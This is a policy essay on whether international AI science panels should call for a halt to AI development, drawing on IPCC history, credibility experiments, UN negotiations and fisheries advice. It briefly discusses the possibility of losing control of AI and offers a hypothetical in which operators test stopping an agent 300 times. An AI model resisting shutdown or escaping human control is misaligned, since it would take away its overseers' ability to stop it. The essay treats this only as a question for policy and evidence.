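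The system also works poorly for possible disasters that nobody can quantify. In its 2007 report the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century, and noted that the range left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of the polar ice sheets. New research suggested that the rise could be much larger, but the report's authors couldn't agree on how far to trust it. Their high standard of evidence served people planning sea walls badly, because planners needed to know about the worst case even if it was doubtful. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (David Frank, 2017) discusses a similar problem in climate economics. It treats the question of how advisers ought to represent an uncertain possibility of catastrophe as an ethical one. Loss of control over AI resembles the ice sheet problem more than it resembles projecting average temperature. Later IPCC guidance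 encouraged authors to describe such extremes, and an AI panel would be wise to start with that guidance.

Delegates have also used calibrated language to contest findings. When governments met online in 2021 to approve the summary on physical science, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the sentence on human responsibility for warming. India's delegate said that confidence differed between the atmosphere, the oceans and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, answered that the sentence was a statement of fact. The delegates agreed to name the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system". Saudi Arabia also opposed calling one cause of warming "dominant", arguing that the word wasn't part of the calibrated vocabulary. Germany, by contrast, argued several times that established facts didn't need calibrated terms.

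O'Reilly thinks the Saudi delegation used these demands partly to slow the meeting down and raise doubts. Even so, the statement that humans have unequivocally warmed the planet stayed in the text. The shared vocabulary gave delegates more to argue about, but the authors could also cite it when they refused demands. Nobody can delay the AI panels in this way, so they could have most of the benefit of calibrated language with fewer drawbacks.

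### What "no scientific guarantee" assumes

Suppose a panel wrote that there is "no scientific guarantee" that people could keep control of the next generation of AI systems. This looks like a finding, and it is true, but it is also true of dams, vaccines and passenger aircraft, since science doesn't guarantee that any of them will work. The sentence is only worth writing if the panel wants readers to think that AI developers should supply a guarantee, or something close to one. By using the word "guarantee", the panel would be setting a standard of proof and putting the burden of meeting it on developers.

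Two panels could apply opposite standards of proof to the same evidence. If operators tried to shut down an agent 300 times and succeeded every time, one panel could write that there is no guarantee they can stop it, and another that there is no evidence they can't. Both would be correct. A third panel could write that operators succeeded in all 300 tests, that this is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, and that nobody knows whether the agent would behave the same way outside a test. Only the third version lets readers apply their own standard.

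Aviation has largely avoided this problem because public authorities set the standard. American and European regulators require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which they take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. An engineer who reports that a design falls short is applying the regulators' number. Governments have not agreed on a number for AI, so whoever drafts a panel's report supplies one, often without noticing.

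The UN panel's own sentence on control is better than "no scientific guarantee", because a method can be "reliable" without being certain to work. But the sentence doesn't specify how reliable a method would have to be. The forty people who agreed on the word by broad consensus may not all have had the same standard in mind. Whether readers take the sentence as a reason to halt development depends a good deal on which standard they assume.

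Betz and Douglas disagree about whether science can be free of values, but they would give nearly the same advice on a sentence like this. Betz points out that Douglas favours stating results conditionally, so that readers can see the value judgement and replace it with their own. The panel could write that current methods fail if operators must be able to stop a system 99% of the time, and then say whether they would still fail at 90%. If they fail at both, the finding is very strong because it hardly depends on the choice of standard. A government would want to know before halting development if they fail only at the stricter one.

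## Does calling for action cost scientists their credibility?

Bengio argues for restraint partly by predicting that people will trust scientists' facts less once the scientists recommend policies. Experiments over the past decade only partly support this prediction. Individual scientists who recommend a policy usually lose little credibility or none. A scientific journal that endorsed a presidential candidate lost a lot of credibility, but only among the other candidate's supporters. So it matters whether one scientist or an institution is speaking, and whether the audience already dislikes the message. None of these experiments involved AI or an international panel.

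### Individual scientists who recommend policies

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans each read a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts promoting an interview he had given. The most neutral post reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million. Others set out the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without naming a policy, or argued for a specific one.

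One of the researchers writes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that Wilson stayed just as credible when he called for action in general, and even when he called for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and the loss was slight, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Trust in the wider scientific community hardly changed. Kotcher's team suspects that people were reacting to nuclear power rather than to advocacy itself. A call to halt AI development is probably more like the call for nuclear plants than the call for coal cuts, because a halt is a specific measure that many people would oppose.

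However, this was a mild test, because participants saw a post about an interview but not the interview itself, and they rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man who matched the stereotype of a scientist, which may have given him more freedom to advocate.

When the topic is uncontroversial, advocacy may even help a scientist's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults a text by a fictional professor on replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he gave only the facts, and in the other he urged everyone to get rid of their tiles. Readers found the advocate more credible overall, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. But the researchers also had the advocate mention his own garden and the uncertainty in the science,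 so his call to action may not be why readers found him more credible.

Activism seems to damage scientists' credibility slightly more than public outreach does. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans saw profiles of two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and spoke to the media. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent, by about 0.15 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and by convention an effect of 0.2 is small.) In a second experiment, with 636 people, the activist engaged in civil disobedience, and participants also lost some trust in that scientist's whole field.

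*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on climate scientists, concludes that the effects of advocacy depend on the speaker, the audience and the kind of advocacy. Lancaster University's summary of the review, *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, reports no consistent evidence that advocacy either strengthens or undermines credibility. The benefits of speaking out also look modest. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found in a sample of 2,856 Americans that a scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest did not reduce public support for oil and gas drilling. Scientists who stay silent to protect their reputations may be overestimating the risk, though a public stand may also change fewer minds than its supporters expect.

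### When an institution takes sides

The most striking evidence for Bengio's prediction comes from a study of the journal Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden for US president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

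Trump supporters who read about Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden rated the journal 0.85 standard deviations lower on how well informed it was, and 0.63 lower on whether it was unbiased, than those who didn't. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. The gap between the two groups' ratings of how well informed Nature was grew from about 0.39 standard deviations to 1.35. The endorsement didn't noticeably change anyone's opinion of either candidate.

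The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, while the Delta variant was spreading quickly. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the redesign asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. This should worry an AI panel more than a lower survey score, because a minister who dislikes one report may not read the next.

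Trump supporters also lost trust in American scientists in general, but the drop was small, between 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. Their belief in human-caused climate change didn't measurably change.

Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* describes three newer experiments by Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), with 6,281 participants. The researchers showed people real endorsements that several journals had published before the 2020 and 2024 elections. Both conservatives and moderates lost trust in science as an institution, and a scientific body can less easily dismiss moderates as people whose trust it had already lost.

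Zhang's experiment differs from Kotcher's in both speaker and message. In Kotcher's, a person recommended a climate policy, while in Zhang's, a journal recommended a candidate. Together, the experiments don't show how much of the damage came from who was speaking and how much from what they said, so we can't conclude from them that individuals can advocate safely while institutions can't. Zhang stresses the difference in message, since asking people to vote a certain way is a stronger form of advocacy than supporting a policy.

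A panel's call to halt AI development would come from an institution, as in Zhang's experiment, and recommend a policy, as in Kotcher's. The loss of credibility would probably fall between the two results. It could be closer to Zhang's in a country where one party had adopted the halt and the other had rejected it.

### Readers who dislike the message

Average credibility ratings can hide the reactions that matter most to a panel. In Kotcher's experiment, conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. If some readers distrust a climate scientist even when he only reports a measurement, barring a panel from making recommendations won't restore their trust.

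Scientists may still be able to lose less trust by phrasing a recommendation differently. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) tested this on three disputes in Germany, with about 2,000 people in each. The disputes were over closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves that enter residential areas. Participants read a news item in which a scientist reported a finding and recommended a policy.

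In one version, the scientist said that his findings left no doubt and that politicians must now listen to the science. Post and Bienzeisler call this speaker an epistocrat, someone who treats knowledge as a licence to rule. In the other version, he reported the same findings and favoured the same policy, but acknowledged the other interests at stake and called for an open debate. They call him an honest broker, although he argues for a single option, which Pielke's honest broker does not.

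The table shows how much more participants trusted the second version if they were fairly strongly opposed to the policy, in standard deviations.

| Policy the scientist favoured | Gain in trust in the scientist | Gain in trust in his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping schools open | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Closing schools | No clear effect | 0.31 |
| Banning domestic flights | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Keeping domestic flights | 0.76 | 0.58 |
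| Shooting wolves | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Protecting wolves | 0.51 | 0.48 |

It mostly didn't matter which version people read if they already agreed with the scientist. The effects may have been smaller for schools because Germans had been arguing about school closures for a year and had probably made up their minds about the experts too.

Post and Bienzeisler showed that opponents of a policy mind a scientist's recommending it less when the scientist admits that evidence alone can't settle the matter. They did not test whether making a recommendation reduces trust, because both versions recommended a policy. A panel that wanted to call for a halt could apply this finding by stating what people would lose from a halt and leaving governments to weigh it.

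The softer version might, however, persuade fewer people to support the policy. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but did not measure it. A call that invites debate would also be less useful to developers who will stop only if they are confident that their rivals will stop too.

### What people say they want from scientists

Surveys that ask people directly tend to find support for advocacy, though less worldwide than in some rich countries. Van Sebille and colleagues report that in *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2021), 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. Advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but more concerned with the interests of society, and no less honest or trustworthy.

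Calling for action may still be worthwhile for a scientist if it makes them seem less objective but just as honest. It would be less worthwhile for a panel, because governments can find plenty of honest people who care about society, and they set up a scientific panel to get an assessment that doesn't depend on what its writers want to happen.

Cologna also led *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), which surveyed 71,922 people. About 49% agreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, 23% disagreed, and the rest chose the middle option. Far more, 83%, wanted scientists to communicate with the public about science.

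The people scientists would most need to persuade are often the least keen to hear their advice. Thürmer and colleagues cite an American survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

### From survey respondents to diplomats

Most of the experiments used members of the public in one rich democracy, who read about a scientist once and answered questions a few minutes later. Remsö, Schmidt and colleagues note in *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology* that research on ideology and trust in climate scientists has focused mainly on Western, English-speaking countries. The UN panel's most important readers are officials from every region, who will see its reports year after year.

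Diplomats also work under instructions. A delegate might attack a report she believes, or praise one she doubts, because of her government's position on a halt. Surveys measure belief, which is only one influence on what a delegation says in public, so we can learn very little about governments from the size of the effects.

Officials may also ask their own scientists what to make of a report. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates the worry that advocates lose credibility with the public from the worry that they lose it with other scientists. A government's scientific advisers have more in common with other scientists, whom the experiments on public trust didn't cover.

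One of Zhang's results probably does apply to AI panels. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement did two to three times as much damage with those who had thought Nature very unlikely to endorse anyone as with those who were sure that it had. This suggests that people revised their opinion of the journal because they had learned something about it, and diplomats can do the same with a panel.

Suppose a delegate thinks there is an 80% chance that a panel is impartial and a 20% chance that its members want to stop AI whatever the evidence. She doubts that AI is very dangerous, so she gives an impartial panel only a 10% chance of calling for a halt, and a biased one a 50% chance. If the panel does call for a halt, the probability that it is impartial falls to

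(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 44%.

A second delegate starts with the same trust in the panel but thinks the danger is serious, so he gives an impartial panel the same 50% chance of calling for a halt as a biased one. He therefore doesn't take the call as evidence of bias, and his trust in the panel stays at 80%. After the call, the two delegates disagree about the panel, though neither has reasoned badly.

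Avoiding recommendations only partly protects a panel, because an alarming finding could divide the two delegates in the same way if the first thought an impartial panel was unlikely to reach it. A pause condition agreed in advance would protect the panel better. If governments had set the condition and independent tests clearly showed that it had been met, both delegates would expect any panel to report it, and neither would have reason to trust the panel less for doing so.

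Both AI panels have repeatedly told governments that they don't prescribe policy, so a sudden call to halt development would be among the most surprising things they could publish. Such a call from the UN panel would be less surprising if the UN General Assembly first changed the panel's mandate to allow recommendations.

### The co-chairs' own campaigns

The panels themselves have not called for a halt, but Bengio came close to doing so in his own name before he joined the UN panel. He signed the March 2023 pause letter and, that May, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025, while chairing the Safety Report, he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support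 and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely.

The last of these is the most awkward for the UN panel, because its forty scientists, chosen by the General Assembly, are an obvious group to ask whether that consensus exists. If governments asked them, one of the panel's co-chairs would be helping to judge a condition he had already endorsed as a campaigner.

Bengio has continued to speak out as co-chair. On 15 September 2026, he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He said the world must govern the technology through institutions and treaties, and that society "needs time" to put these in place. He didn't call for a halt in the interview, but he did recommend policy, which the UN panel avoided doing in its own brief on loss of control that month.

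Ressa has a shorter record on AI development. Besides calling the risks "too high" in July, she announced the call for AI red lines at the General Assembly in September 2025. Both co-chairs signed the call.

The UN panel separates its members' opinions from its findings mainly through its procedures. Members are free to campaign, but Bengio can't put his own view into a report without persuading colleagues who may disagree. But he has the final say over the text of the Safety Report, so someone who distrusts his politics has more reason to worry about that report than about the UN panel.

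Readers can still miss the distinction between a scientist's views and a panel's findings, or refuse to accept it. RTL Today introduces Bengio as a professor, a Turing Award winner and the founder of LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe and trustworthy AI. It doesn't mention either panel, so the public is less likely to confuse his views with the panels' findings. But delegates who work with the UN panel know who he is, and critics such as Salvaggio have already used his warnings against the panel.

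The day after the interview, the governments of Canada and Germany awarded 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, Bengio's organisation. Nothing suggests that the money affected what he said, and he had held these views for years. But someone who objects to panel members with jobs at technology companies could also fairly object to a co-chair whose organisation receives government money to develop an alternative. The UN panel's disclosure rule matters more when a member is also campaigning.

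The experiments on individual scientists suggest that Bengio's campaigning does little harm to his personal credibility with the general public. They provide less evidence about its effect on the panels, and an episode from the 1980s is a reason for caution. Frank Press, who was president of the US National Academy of Sciences at the time, told Pielke in 2006 that the academy had never studied President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles because about 60% of its members had signed a petition against the plan. Press believed politicians would dismiss any report the academy wrote, however balanced the committee, because the academy seemed to have taken a side already.

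Press was explaining his own decision some twenty years later, and nobody knows how politicians would have received the report, because the academy never wrote it. The American Physical Society did publish a technical study of the plan's laser and particle-beam weapons in 1987, so scientific bodies could still contribute. Bengio and Ressa are only two of the panel's forty members, but they present its work to governments and journalists, so their signatures are more conspicuous than those of most academy members.

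The IPCC has faced this problem too. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after errors in one of its reports. The reviewers noted criticism of the IPCC's leaders for seeming to advocate particular climate policies, and recommended guidelines on who should speak for the IPCC and how. They said advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility, but in 2017 Kotcher's team published evidence that it often doesn't.

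A rule for the AI panels' chairs could let them discuss policy, as long as they say each time that they are speaking for themselves and that the panel has taken no position. Post and Bienzeisler's results suggest that opponents respond well when a scientist is open about the limits of the evidence. A chair who has signed a call to ban superintelligence could also let a colleague present the panel's findings on that subject.

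## Would governments stay at the table?

Experiments on readers' trust are a poor guide to how governments would react to a call for a halt. But governments have already negotiated the UN panel's mandate, voted on its members and told it what they want. Defenders of the non-prescription rule expect it to keep rival states involved, which was Ressa's point about Washington and Beijing. So far Beijing has taken part and Washington mostly hasn't, and the rule doesn't explain either choice very well.

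### How governments narrowed the mandate

In March 2024 an advisory group to the Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel that would report every six months and give governments early warning of risks, according to Devex. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that followed and summarised governments' views in February 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which contains that summary, still had the panel scanning the horizon and offering "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". The resolution that the General Assembly adopted that August includes neither task.

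| Text (2025) | What the panel would produce | What governments would produce on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, February | Assessments, horizon scanning and early warnings | Non-binding outputs |
| First revision, May | A "policy-relevant" annual report and thematic briefs | A General Assembly declaration |
| Second revision, early June | A "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report and briefs | A chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
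| Third revision, late June | The same | A General Assembly resolution |
| Adopted text, August | The same | "Common understandings" to inform the review |

CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, dates the word "non-prescriptive" to 4 June in its *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The drafts don't record which government asked for the word, so they can't show that any rival power made it a condition of taking part.

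The same revision removed a proposed Plenary on AI. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Plenary would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly, meeting twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. Governments therefore gave up a way to steer the panel in the same draft that barred it from telling them what to do. This may have been a coincidence, but Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that these countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and that the Global North "fervently opposed" any such link.

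Whether or not anyone intended a trade, the two changes fit together, because governments can more easily tolerate scientists they don't control if those scientists don't give them instructions. Some governments were still uneasy. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) quotes Iran's position that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". If the panel called for a halt, such governments would have a good argument for bringing back the Plenary, or for approving the panel's text line by line, as they do with IPCC summaries, and the panel could lose its independence even if every government stayed.

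Most of the hard bargaining seems to have been about issues other than the word "non-prescriptive". By mid-June the Group of 77 and China had said they could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). They wanted more help for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies, and a leading role for states. In the third revision, the UN General Assembly's negotiators added a paragraph on building countries' AI capacity and a reference to open AI models. They also specified that the resolution did not cover the military development or use of AI, and left "non-prescriptive" unchanged.

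Governments were also reluctant to commit themselves. The plan for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, and the fourth revision replaced it with a declaration. On 17 July the two ambassadors leading the talks, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put that version under a silence procedure, meaning it would pass unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Somebody presumably did, because the text the Assembly adopted almost six weeks later was weaker. It dropped the declaration, and governments agreed only to seek common understandings. Since they could not commit to a declaration, they are unlikely to welcome a panel's call for a halt.

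### The vote against the panel

The United States did not formally oppose the resolution when the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. A month later Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" efforts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue.

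When the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted yes.

The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. Newsday reports that the United States also objected because it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and because it thought the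 UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, whom it accused of having close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The UN's summary of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote.

The non-prescription rule could have eased only one of the American objections, the fear that the UN would regulate AI. It evidently didn't, even though the panel had no power to regulate and had not yet published anything. A defender of the rule could fairly reply that a call for a halt would give this objection a basis it now lacks. Allies that voted yes in February could then find it harder to tell Washington that its fear was unfounded.

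The American position also rests partly on a disagreement about the science. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in his 2025 speech. A government that believes this will dislike a finding about loss of control with or without a recommendation.

The Trump administration's hostility wasn't entirely new. Devex reported in 2024 that the Biden administration was already discouraging the UN's ambitions to govern AI. But the Biden administration also sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI and signed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States turned away from this cooperation under Trump, and its opposition extended beyond the panel. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before. According to the Arms Control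 Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States again objected to a path towards global governance.

### What China wants from the panel

China has supported the UN panel throughout, for reasons that have little to do with scientific restraint. It worked with the Group of 77 on the Global Digital Compact and promoted state sovereignty and non-interference, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). CSIS thinks the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain influence while the United States withdraws. At the Security Council in 2025, China's vice foreign minister condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls.

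When the panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, China's delegate asked them to uphold "scientific neutrality", according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript. The delegate also hoped that the report's recommendations would be "practical, effective, and actionable". China asked for advice on how developing countries could build up their AI industries, and it wanted countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technology openly.

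Beijing's support therefore probably depends more on what the panel recommends than on whether it recommends anything. A call to spread AI more widely would suit China, but a call to stop training frontier models would restrict Chinese companies trying to catch up with American ones. China might accept a halt that stopped the leading companies first, but the United States would object to that.

China has an alternative forum if the UN stops being useful. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. China also nominates an adviser to the Safety Report, which commits it to very little.

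### What other governments asked for

About 35 delegations spoke at the June briefing, and none asked the panel to call for a halt. The United States does not appear in the transcript. The same governments often demanded both neutrality and advice.

India endorsed the Group of 77's request for recommendations and then warned the panel in its own speech against prescribing policy. The two positions are compatible if India wants practical help but not instructions. The Philippines asked for specific recommendations for developing countries, and Morocco wanted the panel to explain how to close the gap in access to AI. Switzerland, which isn't in the Group of 77, said that drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role.

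Russia insisted that the panel stay politically neutral and keep out of military matters. But its delegate also asked what steps the panel thought would ensure human oversight of AI, given that AI systems now help to develop their successors. The question came close to inviting a recommendation. Bengio replied that scientists do not yet know how to make sure AI systems follow instructions, and he left governments to decide what steps to take.

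A few delegations wanted the panel to speak up. France urged its members not to be afraid of sounding the alarm. The United Kingdom asked, much as the European Union had, how members would show that findings pointed to "a clear need for governance action" without exceeding their mandate. Uganda and Indonesia described the panel as a source of early warning, although governments had left that phrase out of the resolution. The panel probably has more room to warn than its members have used. But South Korea wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", so it would presumably want strong evidence behind a warning.

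At the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following month, according to Tanner and colleagues, the European Union again asked for independent science that governments could trust, and said countries should not compete by lowering their standards. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. This was modest representation, but the US seat had been empty the previous September. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion credited the panel's report with extending the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

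Safety was still not most governments' first concern. More than 1,500 people and organisations sent written submissions before the Geneva meeting, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A panel that called for a halt would be asking many of its supporters to put safety, which some of them would see as a rich country's worry, ahead of what they joined the process to get.

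### What the American exit from the IPCC proves

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The White House said that many of them promoted radical climate policies, global governance or ideological programmes that conflicted with American sovereignty and economic strength. It did not accuse the IPCC of breaking its own rule against prescribing policy.

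All three scientific bodies avoid prescribing policy, and the United States has distanced itself from all three:

| Body | Can governments change the text? | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Yes, they approve the summary line by line | Ordered withdrawal in January 2026 |
| UN panel | No | Voted against appointing the members in February 2026, but sent an official to the Dialogue in July |
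| Safety Report | No, they only advise | Nominated an adviser for the first edition, but is not among the nominators for the second |

The IPCC case shows that restraint does not guarantee participation. American delegates could object to any line of an IPCC summary, a protection neither AI panel offers, and the United States left anyway. But restraint may still help. The country took part in the IPCC for more than three decades under the same rule, including throughout Trump's first term, and nobody knows whether it would have stayed that long in a body that told it to close coal plants.

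Advocacy was probably not the main reason the United States left the IPCC. Trump's list also included a technical body, the International Cotton Advisory Committee, which mostly publishes statistics and organises meetings about cotton. Pielke and other critics might still say that the IPCC drove the United States away by drifting into advocacy, and the White House's complaint about climate policies gives this some support.

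A general dislike of international bodies explains that list better, and also explains why the United States opposed the UN panel before the panel had published anything. The history of the Safety Report supports this explanation too, because the American administration changed between the two editions while the report's rule on recommendations stayed the same. An absence from a list of nominators is much weaker evidence than a vote, though, since it doesn't reveal a motive.

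The US administration does cooperate with other countries when it sets the terms. In June 2026 it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a joint statement on AI opportunities at a summit on supply chains, and in September it reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It seems to object specifically to bodies that might govern AI and that it doesn't lead. If so, the panel has little to gain in Washington by staying quiet while this administration lasts, and the case for staying quiet depends mostly on how other governments and later US administrations would respond.

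### Who would have to take part in a halt

A halt would need the United States and China above all. The panel estimates that they have about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. If all 117 governments that voted for the panel's members enforced a halt and the United States did not, about three-quarters of that computing power would keep running. If only the United States and China stopped, about a tenth would keep running. The panel's broad support in the General Assembly would therefore help much less with a halt than with most of its other work.

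The remaining tenth would matter more the longer a halt lasted, because companies could move their work to countries that had not joined. A long halt would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the main makers of advanced chips and the machines that produce them, because they could limit how quickly anyone built new capacity. The Netherlands joined the American supply-chain initiative in June and Taiwan endorsed its principles, so both would probably consult the US government before acting on a UN panel's advice.

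Governments aren't members of the UN panel, so none can leave it as the United States left the IPCC. The two Americans on the panel, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve despite their government's vote. A government that wanted to punish the panel would have to target its mandate, funding or members.

The second revision of the UN General Assembly's resolution provided only for governments to review the panel in 2027, but the final text also lets them decide whether its mandate continues. A call for a halt before that review would risk the panel's existence. The members' terms end later, on 11 February 2029, when the Assembly will have to appoint successors if it keeps the panel.

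If the panel called for a halt, another American vote against the panel would prove nothing about the call's effect, because the United States had already voted against it before it said anything about halts. A drop from the 117 votes in favour would not prove much, because attendance varies and 72 countries missed the last vote. The panel's supporters should worry if governments that voted yes in February 2026 switched to no and cited the call as their reason. China and India matter most, because many developing countries might follow them. If a motion to let governments approve the panel's reports passed, it would be nearly as bad as abolishing the panel.

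Changes in funding would be a quicker signal of governments' support. Chatham House reports that the panel's secretariat apparently depends on voluntary contributions, some of them from technology companies, and Bengio asked governments in June to keep paying for in-person meetings. If several donors withdrew within months of a call for a halt, the panel could struggle to produce its next report. Resignations would also be informative, especially if the Chinese or Russian members left together while colleagues who shared their scientific views stayed.

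A panel that called for a halt would be in serious trouble if governments that had relied on its findings, such as those of the European Union, began commissioning their own assessments because they no longer trusted the panel's. Angry speeches would be a much weaker sign of trouble. A delegation could denounce the call and cite the panel's findings in a negotiation the same day, and the panel would still be doing its job.

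## Scientific bodies that already advise halts

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body founded in 1902, sometimes advises boats to catch none of a particular fish. It supplies much of the scientific advice given to fisheries ministers in northern Europe, who regularly overrule their advisers while citing them as an authority in the same negotiations. Other expert groups have similar jobs. Monitoring boards recommend ending clinical trials early, and committees at the World Health Organization (WHO) advise on declaring international emergencies. In 1974 a committee of biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. All of these groups have angered people, and most have kept their standing, for different reasons.

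### Zero catch for North Sea cod

Governments ask ICES every year how much their fleets can take from each stock, and they have already set their goals. Britain's Fisheries Act 2020 aims to keep stocks above the level that can produce the maximum sustainable yield, which is the largest catch that people can take indefinitely (quoted in UK government, *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, 2024).

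ICES has turned the goal into a formula. When the weight of spawning fish (*B*) drops below a trigger level, the advised fishing rate drops in proportion:

advised rate = full rate × *B* / trigger level

The full rate would give the maximum sustainable yield from a healthy stock. For the northwestern group of North Sea cod, ICES's *Advice and Scenarios Database* gives a full rate of 0.196, a trigger of 40,823 tonnes and a 2026 spawning stock of 35,837 tonnes. The advised rate is therefore 0.196 × 35,837 / 40,823, or about 0.172, which allows a catch of 8,670 tonnes. ICES also uses a lower danger level, below which a stock will probably produce fewer young.

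The northwestern cod mix with two other groups for much of the year, and boats catch them together. The southern group, one of these two, was already in danger. ICES estimated that it had a 44% chance of being below its danger level in 2027 even if nobody caught any cod in 2026. ICES advised a catch of zero in 2026 if governments wanted to take precautions for all three groups. If they took precautions only for the southern group, the other two could supply 12,280 tonnes, but the southern group's chance of staying below the danger level would rise to 67%.

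Britain, the EU and Norway set the limit at 14,034 tonnes, more than either figure. In the agreed record (Scottish Government, *European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom*), they noted the advice for a zero catch and "the urgency of the situation". They said they had used the full fishing rate for the two healthier groups. This dropped the part of the formula that protects a stock when it is low, and raised the figure for northwestern cod from 8,670 tonnes to 9,712. They also agreed to close more spawning grounds and restrict cod fishing in the southern North Sea.

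Norway, the EU and the UK had reasons not to stop cod fishing altogether. According to SeafoodSource's *Norway, EU, UK agree to cut quotas in North Sea*, the catch limit they agreed was already 44% lower than in 2025. The Shetland Fishermen's Association, which had called a zero catch "fleet-ending madness", estimated that this cut alone would cost the islands' 23,000 people £16 million. ICES isn't asked to weigh losses like these against the survival of the cod, and it doesn't do so.

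| Year | ICES advice with precautions for all three groups | ICES advice with precautions for the southern group only | Limit governments set | Expected catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 tonnes | 12,280 tonnes | 14,034 tonnes | 21,131 tonnes |
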